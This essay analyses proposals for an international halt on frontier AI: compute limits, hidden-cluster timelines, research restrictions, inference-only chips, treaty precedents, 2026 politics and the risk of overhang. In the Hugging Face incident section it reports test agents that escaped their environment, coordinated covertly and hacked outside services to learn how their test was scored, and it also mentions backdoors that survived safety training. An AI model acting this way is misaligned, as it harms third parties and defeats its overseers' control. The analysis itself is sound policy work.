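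Another proposal is to slow the connections between chips so that they can't work together on a large training run. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, raised the idea of limiting communication with chips outside an approved group to less than one gigabyte a second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that chips with such limits built in do not exist, and that progress in distributed training may make the limits less useful. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between machines on different continents.

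### How long a hidden cluster would need

The time a hidden cluster would take to reach a training limit is:

time = limit / (chips × speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the training run achieves. An H100's top speed is roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. At 50 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s perform 5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two million seconds, or 23 days.

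A training run at the limit is very different from one at the frontier. The statistician William Fithian says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Four months on 100,000 H100s at 50 per cent utilisation would come to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The real total is probably higher, because newer chips are faster. The table uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as a rough figure for a run the size of Astra's.

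| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 days | 4 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 4 months |

The legal limit is thus several hundred times smaller than a run on Astra's scale. A government with 1,000 hidden chips could break the agreement within a month, but would need about three decades to match Astra with today's methods. At the start of a halt, inspectors therefore have to find only enough chips to stop anyone from assembling tens of thousands in secret.

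### Why a fixed limit erodes

That margin would shrink as algorithms improved, because the same level of capability would take less computation to reach. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a training run t years from now could reach the same capability as a run gᵗ times as large today.

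If efficiency tripled each year, a fixed limit would after five years allow training equivalent to 3⁵, or 243, times as much compute today. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then be equivalent to about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, roughly half the figure for Astra. A run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would be equivalent to a run above the Strict Threshold today. The result is very sensitive to the rate. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, the multiple after five years would be 7,776, and the limit would allow training equivalent to about 15 times the figure for Astra.

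Hidden clusters would gain too. After five years of threefold improvement a year, 1,000 hidden H100s could match Astra in about seven weeks instead of 32 years. With sixfold improvement a year, the 16 chips anyone may keep at home could do it in about three months. These figures hold only if the gains work equally well on small clusters and a halt would not slow the research behind them. Both assumptions make cheating look easier, since researchers now test their ideas on large clusters that a halt would take away.

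Governments could respond by lowering the limits each year, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters. If the limits had to fall by a factor of three each year, the cap of 16 H100s would drop below a single chip within three years. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

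Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar invention during a halt could make the limits obsolete before governments had time to revise them. An approach to AI other than deep learning might need so little computation that limits on chips would not affect it.

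### Restrictions on research

The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. It would prohibit work on more capable general AI and work that would undermine verification. A better method for training one model on scattered chips, for example, could both advance general AI and make the halt harder to verify. Research on specific applications, such as self-driving cars, would remain legal.

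Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the limits meaningful. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden work. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence on secret projects. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, because an unknown algorithm would probably mean that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

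This would seriously restrict scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues cite existing US restrictions on publishing some nuclear research as a precedent. But a nuclear weapon also requires uranium or plutonium, whereas an AI researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper and test it on a few chips. It would also be hard to define which research is forbidden, because a more efficient way to train the network in a self-driving car might work for a language model too.

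Secret research is much harder to detect than secret large-scale training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a government might develop new methods on a small hidden cluster and later use them in a large, monitored training run. Inspectors might notice the new methods in that run, but this would not reveal a project that also hid its training.

The estimate of tens of thousands of people is less useful because AI agents could do some of a forbidden project's work. The paper discusses using automatic filters to look for restricted research in everything people ask AI systems and everything the systems produce. That would mean surveillance of all AI users rather than a small profession. Even then, governments would need to monitor virtually all the relevant chips to have high confidence in the result, because running a model takes relatively few chips.

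### Enforcement and revision of the rules

Monitoring can reveal a secret violation, but it can't stop a country that expels the inspectors and starts training openly. The coalition would first restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to such a country, and to those that never joined, then add sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, its members could disrupt the project by other means, at the risk of war.

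*AI breakout time* refers to the time they would have as the breakout time, a term from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. There, it meant the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb if it decided to break the rules. Breakout time is short under the draft because countries keep their chips. A country with 100,000 registered H100s could exceed the training limit in six hours and match Astra in four months. Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments had dismantled both the chips and the factories. They chose the riskier arrangement so that people could keep using existing AI, and because they thought countries would be more likely to accept it.

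An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Members could change the thresholds after the agreement took effect, and could admit other powerful countries to the council. Keeping the council small would let it respond quickly to a new algorithm, but every other country would be following rules that two governments could change.

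Scher and colleagues believed their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but expected it to become less adequate over time. Chips are spreading, and governments that see AI as a source of power may start to build secret facilities. They also acknowledged that newer models depended less on huge training runs because they could get better answers by computing for longer during inference, an improvement that limits on training do not cover.

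### The 2023 compute cap

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), relied much more heavily on the training limit, which it also set at 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers above a lower threshold of 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they were following safety rules. The treaty would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation they used.

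Miotti's proposal treats existing models differently from MIRI's draft. It would prohibit governments and private developers from possessing or using systems above the limit, as well as from training them. Read literally, it would now outlaw DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B and every more powerful model. This would reduce the danger from existing models, but the public would lose most of the AI it uses today.

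Countries would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit as algorithms improve. The treaty does not restrict research, so scientists would avoid the surveillance in MIRI's draft, but the limit would have to keep falling and inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. The treaty also leaves much of the verification to later negotiations. Countries would report their own large concentrations of chips, agree on a procedure for outside inspections and negotiate the creation of an enforcement agency. They would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

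### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, a team of 26 researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Governments would monitor the old chips until enough new ones were available, then phase the old ones out. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, say in the newspaper column *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that such a pause could last a decade or more.

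Inference-only chips are possible because training has to adjust a model's parameters, which requires operations that inference does not. Such a chip would either restrict those operations or have one approved model's parameters built permanently into its circuits. A country that stole or smuggled these chips could run approved models on them but could not train better ones.

This would largely remove the weakness that Scher and colleagues accept in their draft. A country that left the agreement after the old chips were gone would have no large stock of training chips and would first have to make more. Eichengreen and colleagues add that ASML depends on a single German company, Zeiss, for mirrors, and that each of ASML's most advanced machines travels in 20 trucks and three cargo planes. A few governments could therefore obstruct an attempt to rebuild the industry, although Fithian thinks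 they could only slow a superpower determined to rebuild it openly.

Chips with a model built in already exist on a small scale. *Hardwired*, an article on the start-up Taalas, describes a chip that permanently holds Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that is small by frontier standards. Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 words or word fragments a second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, but nobody had published independent tests. The model is not completely fixed, because the chip also has memory for small additions that adjust its behaviour.

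Larger models would be harder to build into chips, partly because each would need its own set of masks, the expensive stencils used to print a chip's circuits. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) presents a design in which different chips share most of their masks. It estimates, from a detailed layout rather than a finished chip, that this would cut mask costs by 86.5 per cent for the first version and 92.3 per cent for later updates. A pause would at least make these chips a better investment, since the model inside would not be out of date within months.

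Replacing the old chips would take years, and until then governments would need the same inspections as under MIRI's draft. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, another account by one of the researchers, Krueger (2026) says that governments could locate more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. Fithian attributes this to the long paper trails businesses leave when they buy such expensive equipment, partly because they can deduct the cost from their taxes. That is convincing for ordinary companies, but less so for a government hiding its own chips.

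Even if the figure is right, the remaining chips could matter. The remaining 0.1 per cent would be 10,000 chips for every 10 million in the world. A government with 10,000 chips as fast as H100s could reach MIRI's training limit in just over two days, but would need about three years to match Astra. That capacity could be acceptable at first under the hardwired pause, which is meant to keep anyone from going well beyond today's frontier.

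In the English version of the column, published in Mint, the researchers also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where scientists could use training-capable chips for openly declared work. Alignment research could continue there, but so could work that makes AI more capable, unless the supervisors prevented it. They also warn that the companies whose models were approved could become monopolists, because nobody could train a better competing model.

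Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, it would grow 59,049-fold in a decade, and 16 hidden H100s could then match Astra in less than two weeks. The pause would slow this progress by leaving researchers with fewer chips for experiments, but inference-only chips could still run models that help design better algorithms. For the pause to last a decade, efficiency would have to improve much more slowly than the 2024 estimate suggests, or governments would have to restrict research as MIRI proposes.

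## Whether governments would agree to a halt and keep to it

MIRI's treaty or a hardwired pause could start only if the governments that control the chips wanted it. Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible", and some people who share the pessimists' fears agree. "Infeasible" can mean any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that governments will never want a halt, that they might want one but could not agree on terms, or that they would sign a treaty and then break it.

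### Wanting a halt, agreeing on it and keeping to it

A president who agreed to halt frontier AI would give up economic growth and military advantage that he expects soon in order to avoid a disaster that he has never seen and that many experts think unlikely. If the halt worked, voters would notice their losses but not the disaster it had prevented.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that sceptics are imagining a leader who misjudges the odds. They say some government might gamble on a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but no leader would want to build superintelligence if he thought it would almost certainly kill him and his children. This is convincing about leaders who accept MIRI's odds, but leaders also hear much lower estimates of the risk. Senator Sanders, who wants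 a ban, cites Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction, which is closer to the 5 per cent gamble than to near-certain death.

Two governments that both want a halt could still fail to agree on its terms. The country ahead in AI would want to keep its lead, while the other would want to catch up before halting. They would also have to settle how much inspectors may see and who decides when the halt ends. The best reply is that governments have accepted unequal terms before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred all other members from acquiring them, and nearly every country joined it.

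A government might still cheat after signing. A government that feared superintelligence would have no reason to cheat, but some would sign because they were pressured or paid rather than because they were afraid. A halt lasting decades would also outlast the leaders who agreed to it, and their successors might think the danger exaggerated.

### What earlier treaties achieved

| Treaty | What it bans | Checks on compliance | What happened |
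|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear weapons, for every member except the five that already had them | International inspectors keep track of nuclear material | Nine countries now have nuclear weapons |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Each side inspected the other's bases and witnessed the destruction of missiles | The two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles; the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
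| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons | No inspections; members can complain to the UN Security Council | The Soviet Union ran a very large secret programme |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Making and using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, in stages | Countries report their own figures, and scientists measure the air | Use of the chemicals fell by about 99 per cent |

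In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. Yudkowsky and Soares find this record encouraging. They point out that the world has avoided large-scale nuclear war for eighty years, and that the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 to disrupt its nuclear programme. If a halt delayed superintelligence for eighty years, they say, "that might well be enough."

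The Non-Proliferation Treaty, however, failed by the pessimists' standard. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested their first bombs after it took effect in 1970. The world survived because one more nuclear power does not kill everyone, whereas pessimists think one builder of superintelligence would. A halt therefore has to work almost perfectly. Suppose ten countries could each run a secret project, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of building superintelligence. If the chances are independent, the probability that nobody succeeds in twenty years is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. It rises to 67 per cent if only two countries could run such a project, and to 82 per cent if there are ten countries but each has a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent.

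The 1987 missile treaty is a more hopeful precedent, because the two strongest military powers gave up a whole class of working weapons and admitted each other's inspectors. Giving up these weapons reduced their military capability only modestly, since both kept other nuclear missiles that could reach the same targets.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, hid a large weapons programme for most of two decades. It expanded the programme after signing, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President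 Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of the four. Scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), its main cause. They later tightened the cuts into a ban. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members and paid poorer countries' costs, and eventually every UN member joined. When somebody started making one of the banned chemicals again, scientists detected the emissions in air samples and traced much of them to eastern China. The emissions fell soon after the scientists published the evidence.

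### How AI differs

Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans, but nobody has a substitute for more capable AI. AI companies are investing "hundreds of billions of dollars" in it, according to a press release from the sponsors of an American bill to ban superintelligence, reprinted in Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Those companies and their investors would lobby against a treaty. Nuclear and biological weapons had no comparable customers. Under a halt, AI companies could still sell existing AI, so they would lose future growth rather than their present business.

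AI development is also harder to detect than missiles. As long as frontier training needs huge data centres, a dangerous project is much easier to find than a secret biological laboratory, but that difference would shrink as better algorithms reduced the computing power needed. Running a forbidden algorithm also leaves no airborne traces to detect.

Military value also affects whether governments will give up a technology. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention, partly because it thought its nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. No great power has given up its nuclear weapons. Governments seem to regard AI as more like nuclear weapons than biological ones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces want AI so that they can make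 decisions faster than their adversaries. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

If the pessimists are right that nobody could control a superintelligence, then unlike a nuclear weapon, it has no military value. This helps the case for a halt, but only once governments believe it.

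### Countries outside the treaty

Even if the United States and China both kept to a halt, other countries would have reasons to stay out. They would be safer because of the members' restraint, and their companies could sell AI services without the cost of complying. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted MIRI's agreement, adds that small countries may find monitoring expensive for the size of their economies. Researchers could move to a country outside the treaty, and even a handful would help it a great deal because so few people can advance frontier AI. A member could also hide forbidden research in such a country. If an outside project came close to superintelligence and the members were not sure they could stop it, some might abandon the agreement and join the race.

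The proposed agreement would reward countries for joining and penalize them for staying out. Members could use monitored data centres for beneficial applications, and richer members would share poorer ones' costs. Countries outside the agreement would get no new AI chips to replace their old ones as they wore out, and members would ban imports of their AI services. Nobody from a member country could fund, teach or publish forbidden research anywhere, so moving abroad would not protect a researcher from arrest. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to disable its large chip clusters. This withdrawal rule looks weak, because a government that left to build superintelligence would be the least willing to obey it.

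The Montreal Protocol combined trade restrictions and payments in a similar way, which is some evidence that the approach works. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. A coalition of the United States, China and their allies would have more power over a country that wanted to build superintelligence, because no country outside the coalition could make state-of-the-art AI chips, whereas North Korea could make its own plutonium.

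That advantage depends on both great powers being in the coalition. The United States currently uses its control of chips against China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that China was buying few of the chips it could still get because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, a coalition without it would lose much of its power over other countries as well.

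### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 governments had a chance to react to an actual incident rather than a forecast. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI took another four days to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

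OpenAI later acknowledged that the system had also accessed four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company.

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI incident that could move governments to act. This incident fits that description fairly well. A leading developer lost control of hundreds of agents during a test and did not notice for days, though nobody died and the agents were not trying to take over anything. The UN's scientific panel on AI responded in September by warning that safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*, Future of Life Institute). Large technology outages, other cyberattacks and the American midterm elections also affected politics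 that autumn, so the incident can't explain everything governments did next.

### What the United States did

Trump opposed restrictions at first. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", and he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* points out that he did not seem to know the technical meaning of "superintelligence". He had ordered the government to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Since then, American statements about superintelligence have usually referred to AI in general.

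A week later, the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and does not require anyone to stop anything, and The Brussels Times says it focuses mainly on self-regulation. In the same period, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported that Trump also opposed cooperating with Beijing.

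In Congress, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Sanders's office cited the break-ins as a reason for the bill. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" people's abilities across a broad range of tasks, that someone could easily modify to reach that level, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the law could face dissolution, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

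The first definition could be read too broadly. The sponsors' press release describes AI that exceeds people across most domains, but the summary requires only that a system match them across many. Today's best models arguably do that already, so a strict court might apply the ban to products on sale. The pause could end quite soon, because officials could write rules before anyone has solved alignment. The bill would also make it American policy to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence everywhere, which a pessimist would consider its most important provision.

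Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). After the November elections, Sanders called on "the new Democratic majority" to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. If the old Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new one meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump could also veto it. Casar was still campaigning for the bill on 30 November.

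More modest measures have had wider support. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked for faster action on existing AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped their test environments.

### What the United States did with China

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), published on 24 September. Two days later, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The two presidents also agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. On 10 November, Bessent said that he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing models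 before release, and that they would go on competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

On 20 November, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump told reporters, "Problem is, it may be too super," and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a significant change but notes that he gave no details. Bessent said the presidents had agreed to keep people involved in any major military decision that uses AI. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, no written statement from the talks includes that promise, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

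These talks matter for a halt because its supporters expect to start with small promises and build trust. An incident channel could be a useful first step. But a government can follow a rule about who authorises an attack and still train AI models of any capability.

### What other governments did

Concern spread much faster outside the two leading countries. Three leaders raised worries about AI at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in 2017, and 135 did in 2026, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control.

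On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a shared framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He did not ask for a halt, and dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him saying the aim was "not to stop innovation" but to make sure governments could keep up.

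The closing declaration was a political appeal, and Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitment from Washington or Beijing. The newspaper compares this with the Geneva negotiations over autonomous weapons, where countries agreed shortly before the summit only to keep talking until 2028. Those talks began more than ten years ago, and the dangers of such weapons are much easier to imagine than those of superintelligence.

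### What American voters say

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64 per cent of adults said AI development in the United States was too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". The pollster's own account, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), adds that eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, while slightly fewer than half wanted it to prioritise competing with China. Competition with China is the argument politicians most often use against slowing down, but it may carry less weight with voters.

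Two polls suggest that voters would accept a prohibition on superintelligence more readily than a halt at today's level of AI, though MIRI thinks only the halt would be safe. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) summarises the finding as support for slowing AI development but not stopping it. In another poll, more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). The two results are compatible, since someone can want better chatbots without wanting a superintelligence.

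None of these pollsters asked people to choose between a halt and what they might have to give up for it. They surveyed only Americans, and a halt would also require the Chinese government's participation.

### Whether political will can form quickly

People who expect political will to form quickly can point to Trump, who told the UN that he would not rein in AI and within two months, after an incident that killed nobody, promised guardrails with Xi. A worse incident might move him further. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues against waiting for another warning shot, but he wants much more than governments have offered.

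The sceptics can point out that the White House accord is voluntary, that the joint guardrails have no published content, and that the military promise concerns the use of AI rather than its development. Trump still told his audience in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements". Neither he nor Xi has proposed stopping frontier development.

The events of 2026 therefore support the optimists on whether the risk would get attention and the sceptics on whether governments would agree to a halt. The lack of a treaty after four months proves little, since even the Montreal Protocol came two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. The direction of the talks is more informative, because governments responded to a loss of control by discussing tests, incident reports and human oversight, all of which assume that development continues. This makes a halt look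 unlikely in the next few years, but not impossible. A strong pessimist who thinks that a 4 per cent chance of success would justify trying still has reason to pursue a halt, while a moderate who needs a 50 per cent chance does not, unless a failed attempt would do almost no harm.

### When doubt prevents agreement

Some advocates of a halt answer that it is infeasible partly because influential people keep saying so. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told Common Dreams that China was worried about extinction too and that "giving up on international policy prematurely is a loser attitude". The two-player example partly supports him. If both countries put the risk of catastrophe at 50 per cent, each should stop only if it thinks the other is at least 67 per cent likely to stop. If experts persuade each country that the other is only 30 per cent likely to stop, both will build,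 which will make the experts' forecast look correct.

Companies can also make a halt less feasible by lobbying. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI said in Common Dreams (2026) that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would have let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has since promised to make stronger legislation one of his top priorities. Even so, he is not a neutral judge of which rules are possible, because the company he heads helps to write them.

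Trust that others will stop is enough only for governments that would like to stop if others did. A government that thinks the risk is low would still need evidence of danger or a credible penalty. Trust also would not make secret research easier to find, and a country that stopped because it trusted its rivals too much could leave the least careful developer in the lead.

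## Whether a halt would raise the risk

A halt could increase the danger that its supporters want to reduce, for example by leaving the least careful developer in the lead. The AI researcher Nora Belrose gave the first full statement of this objection in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), part of a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. She argued that a pause would make alignment research worse, cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended, and drive development underground or into countries with looser rules. The last part of the essay, on how a pause would work in practice, assumes that some countries would not join, because she thought a worldwide pause very unlikely. She added in a later note that she would oppose a worldwide pause too, since the institutions that enforced it could become a permanent tyranny.

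### What has changed since 2023

When Belrose wrote, pause proposals set GPT-4 as the limit. She thought developers could already align it "pretty well", so a pause would have left alignment researchers with little to work on. A halt today would leave them with models that can work on a research project for days and have broken out of their test environments, so they would have plenty of faults to study.

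She also thought that gradient descent would tend to remove hidden hostile plans almost automatically during training, because a secret plan to kill people does not help a model earn better ratings. But the secret instructions planted in the "Sleeper Agents" experiment survived standard safety training, so training can fail to remove such plans once a model has them.

Belrose expected progress to stay gradual unless a pause disrupted it, partly because each increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement. That leaves out AI systems' contribution to AI research, which METR thinks has already made progress at Anthropic much faster. If capabilities are likely to jump even without a halt, the disruption of gradual progress is a weaker objection to one. Her prediction that better chips would make existing models stronger, by letting them try many ideas and check their own work, has held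 up well. Developers now rely heavily on these methods, so capabilities could rise during a halt even if nobody trained a new model.

### Overhang

If chips and algorithms kept improving during a halt, developers could use years of improvement at once when it ended. They would have little time to find and correct the faults of one model before they had a much stronger one. Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden jumps like this.

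The computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, she calculated, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. AI developers normally make gains of this size quickly. If a developer's computing power grows fourfold a year, as the economist Li Gan (2026) assumes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then effective computing power, the product of the two, grows twelvefold in a normal year. At that pace, a 16-fold improvement takes only a little more than one year.

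The overhang can be much larger if companies also keep buying more chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms. If computing power grows by a factor of c each year during a halt of T years, and efficiency by a factor of g, the overhang in years of normal progress is:

T × ln(c × g) / ln 12

| What continues during a five-year halt | c | g | Growth in effective computing power | Normal progress available at once |
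|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and research, at the old pace | 4 | 3 | 248,832-fold | 5 years |
| Chip production only | 4 | 1 | 1,024-fold | 2.8 years |
| Research only, at the old pace | 1 | 3 | 243-fold | 2.2 years |
| Research only, at a slower pace | 1 | 1.5 | 7.6-fold | 10 months |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | None | None |

Belrose's argument is closest to the second row, because she was criticising proposals that would stop work on software but let chips keep improving. The campaign group PauseAI calls overhang "a serious concern" in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* and says it also supports pausing relevant improvements in chips and algorithms. MIRI's draft treaty is also closest to the second row, because it restricts research but lets factories keep making chips under supervision. The hardwired pause belongs in one of the "research only" rows,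 because it would stop the production of training chips without restricting research.

Governments could also lift the limit in steps. Suppose the overhang is 1,024-fold when the halt ends, and chips and algorithms then resume their normal twelvefold annual growth. If governments let developers use 12 times as much effective computing power each year as the year before, progress continues at its old pace and developers never use the overhang. If governments allow 24 times as much, developers gain an extra factor of two each year and use up the overhang in ten years, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. During that time, each year would bring about 1.28 years of normal progress, so AI would advance 28 per cent faster than before the halt. Belrose is therefore right that a gradual restart can still mean faster progress than if there had been no pause, but a 28 per cent increase is not a sudden jump.

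She doubts that governments would follow such a schedule. If countries outside the pause were catching up, political pressure to lift the limit quickly would grow. Overhang is therefore most dangerous when a halt collapses, because nobody would then control the restart.

The historical evidence is somewhat reassuring. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped progress in a technology, its main input kept improving, and rapid catch-up followed. The closest case was the land speed record. Progress largely stopped from 1939 to 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Jet cars then broke the record repeatedly within two years. But few people spend much money on record-breaking cars, so the delay may have lasted longer than it would in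 an important industry.

The post suggests that overhang is rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely, and because investors and students lose interest in a field that they expect to stay restricted. A halt would also slow the improvement of chips, since AI is one of the main markets for the chips it uses. These are good reasons to expect less overhang than the top row of the table shows, but they are weaker for AI than for earlier technologies because AI systems can themselves do the research needed to catch up. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* concludes that pausing work on software efficiency could greatly increase the maximum speed of a later takeoff if dangerous systems are close. On this view, even the bottom row of the table is not entirely safe, since AI systems could quickly find the improvements that people had not been allowed to look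 for.

Faster progress after a pause may not be more dangerous. Gan models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts in everything, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start lowers that chance to about 70 per cent even if nobody learns anything about safety. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so developers afterwards spend fewer months running each dangerous model before they build the next. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because developers already have a dangerous model while they wait. The result depends on the assumption that the danger of building a stronger model depends on how much stronger it is, not on how quickly developers get there. Belrose would reject that assumption.

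### Whether the careless would take over

Belrose expected the researchers who cared least about safety to join laboratories in countries without a pause, perhaps by working remotely. Governments outside the pause would invest more in AI because they saw a chance to overtake the countries that had paused. Something similar could happen between companies in one country. A commenter on *Is pausing AI possible* worries that responsible laboratories would obey the spirit of a badly written law while the least responsible one found the loopholes.

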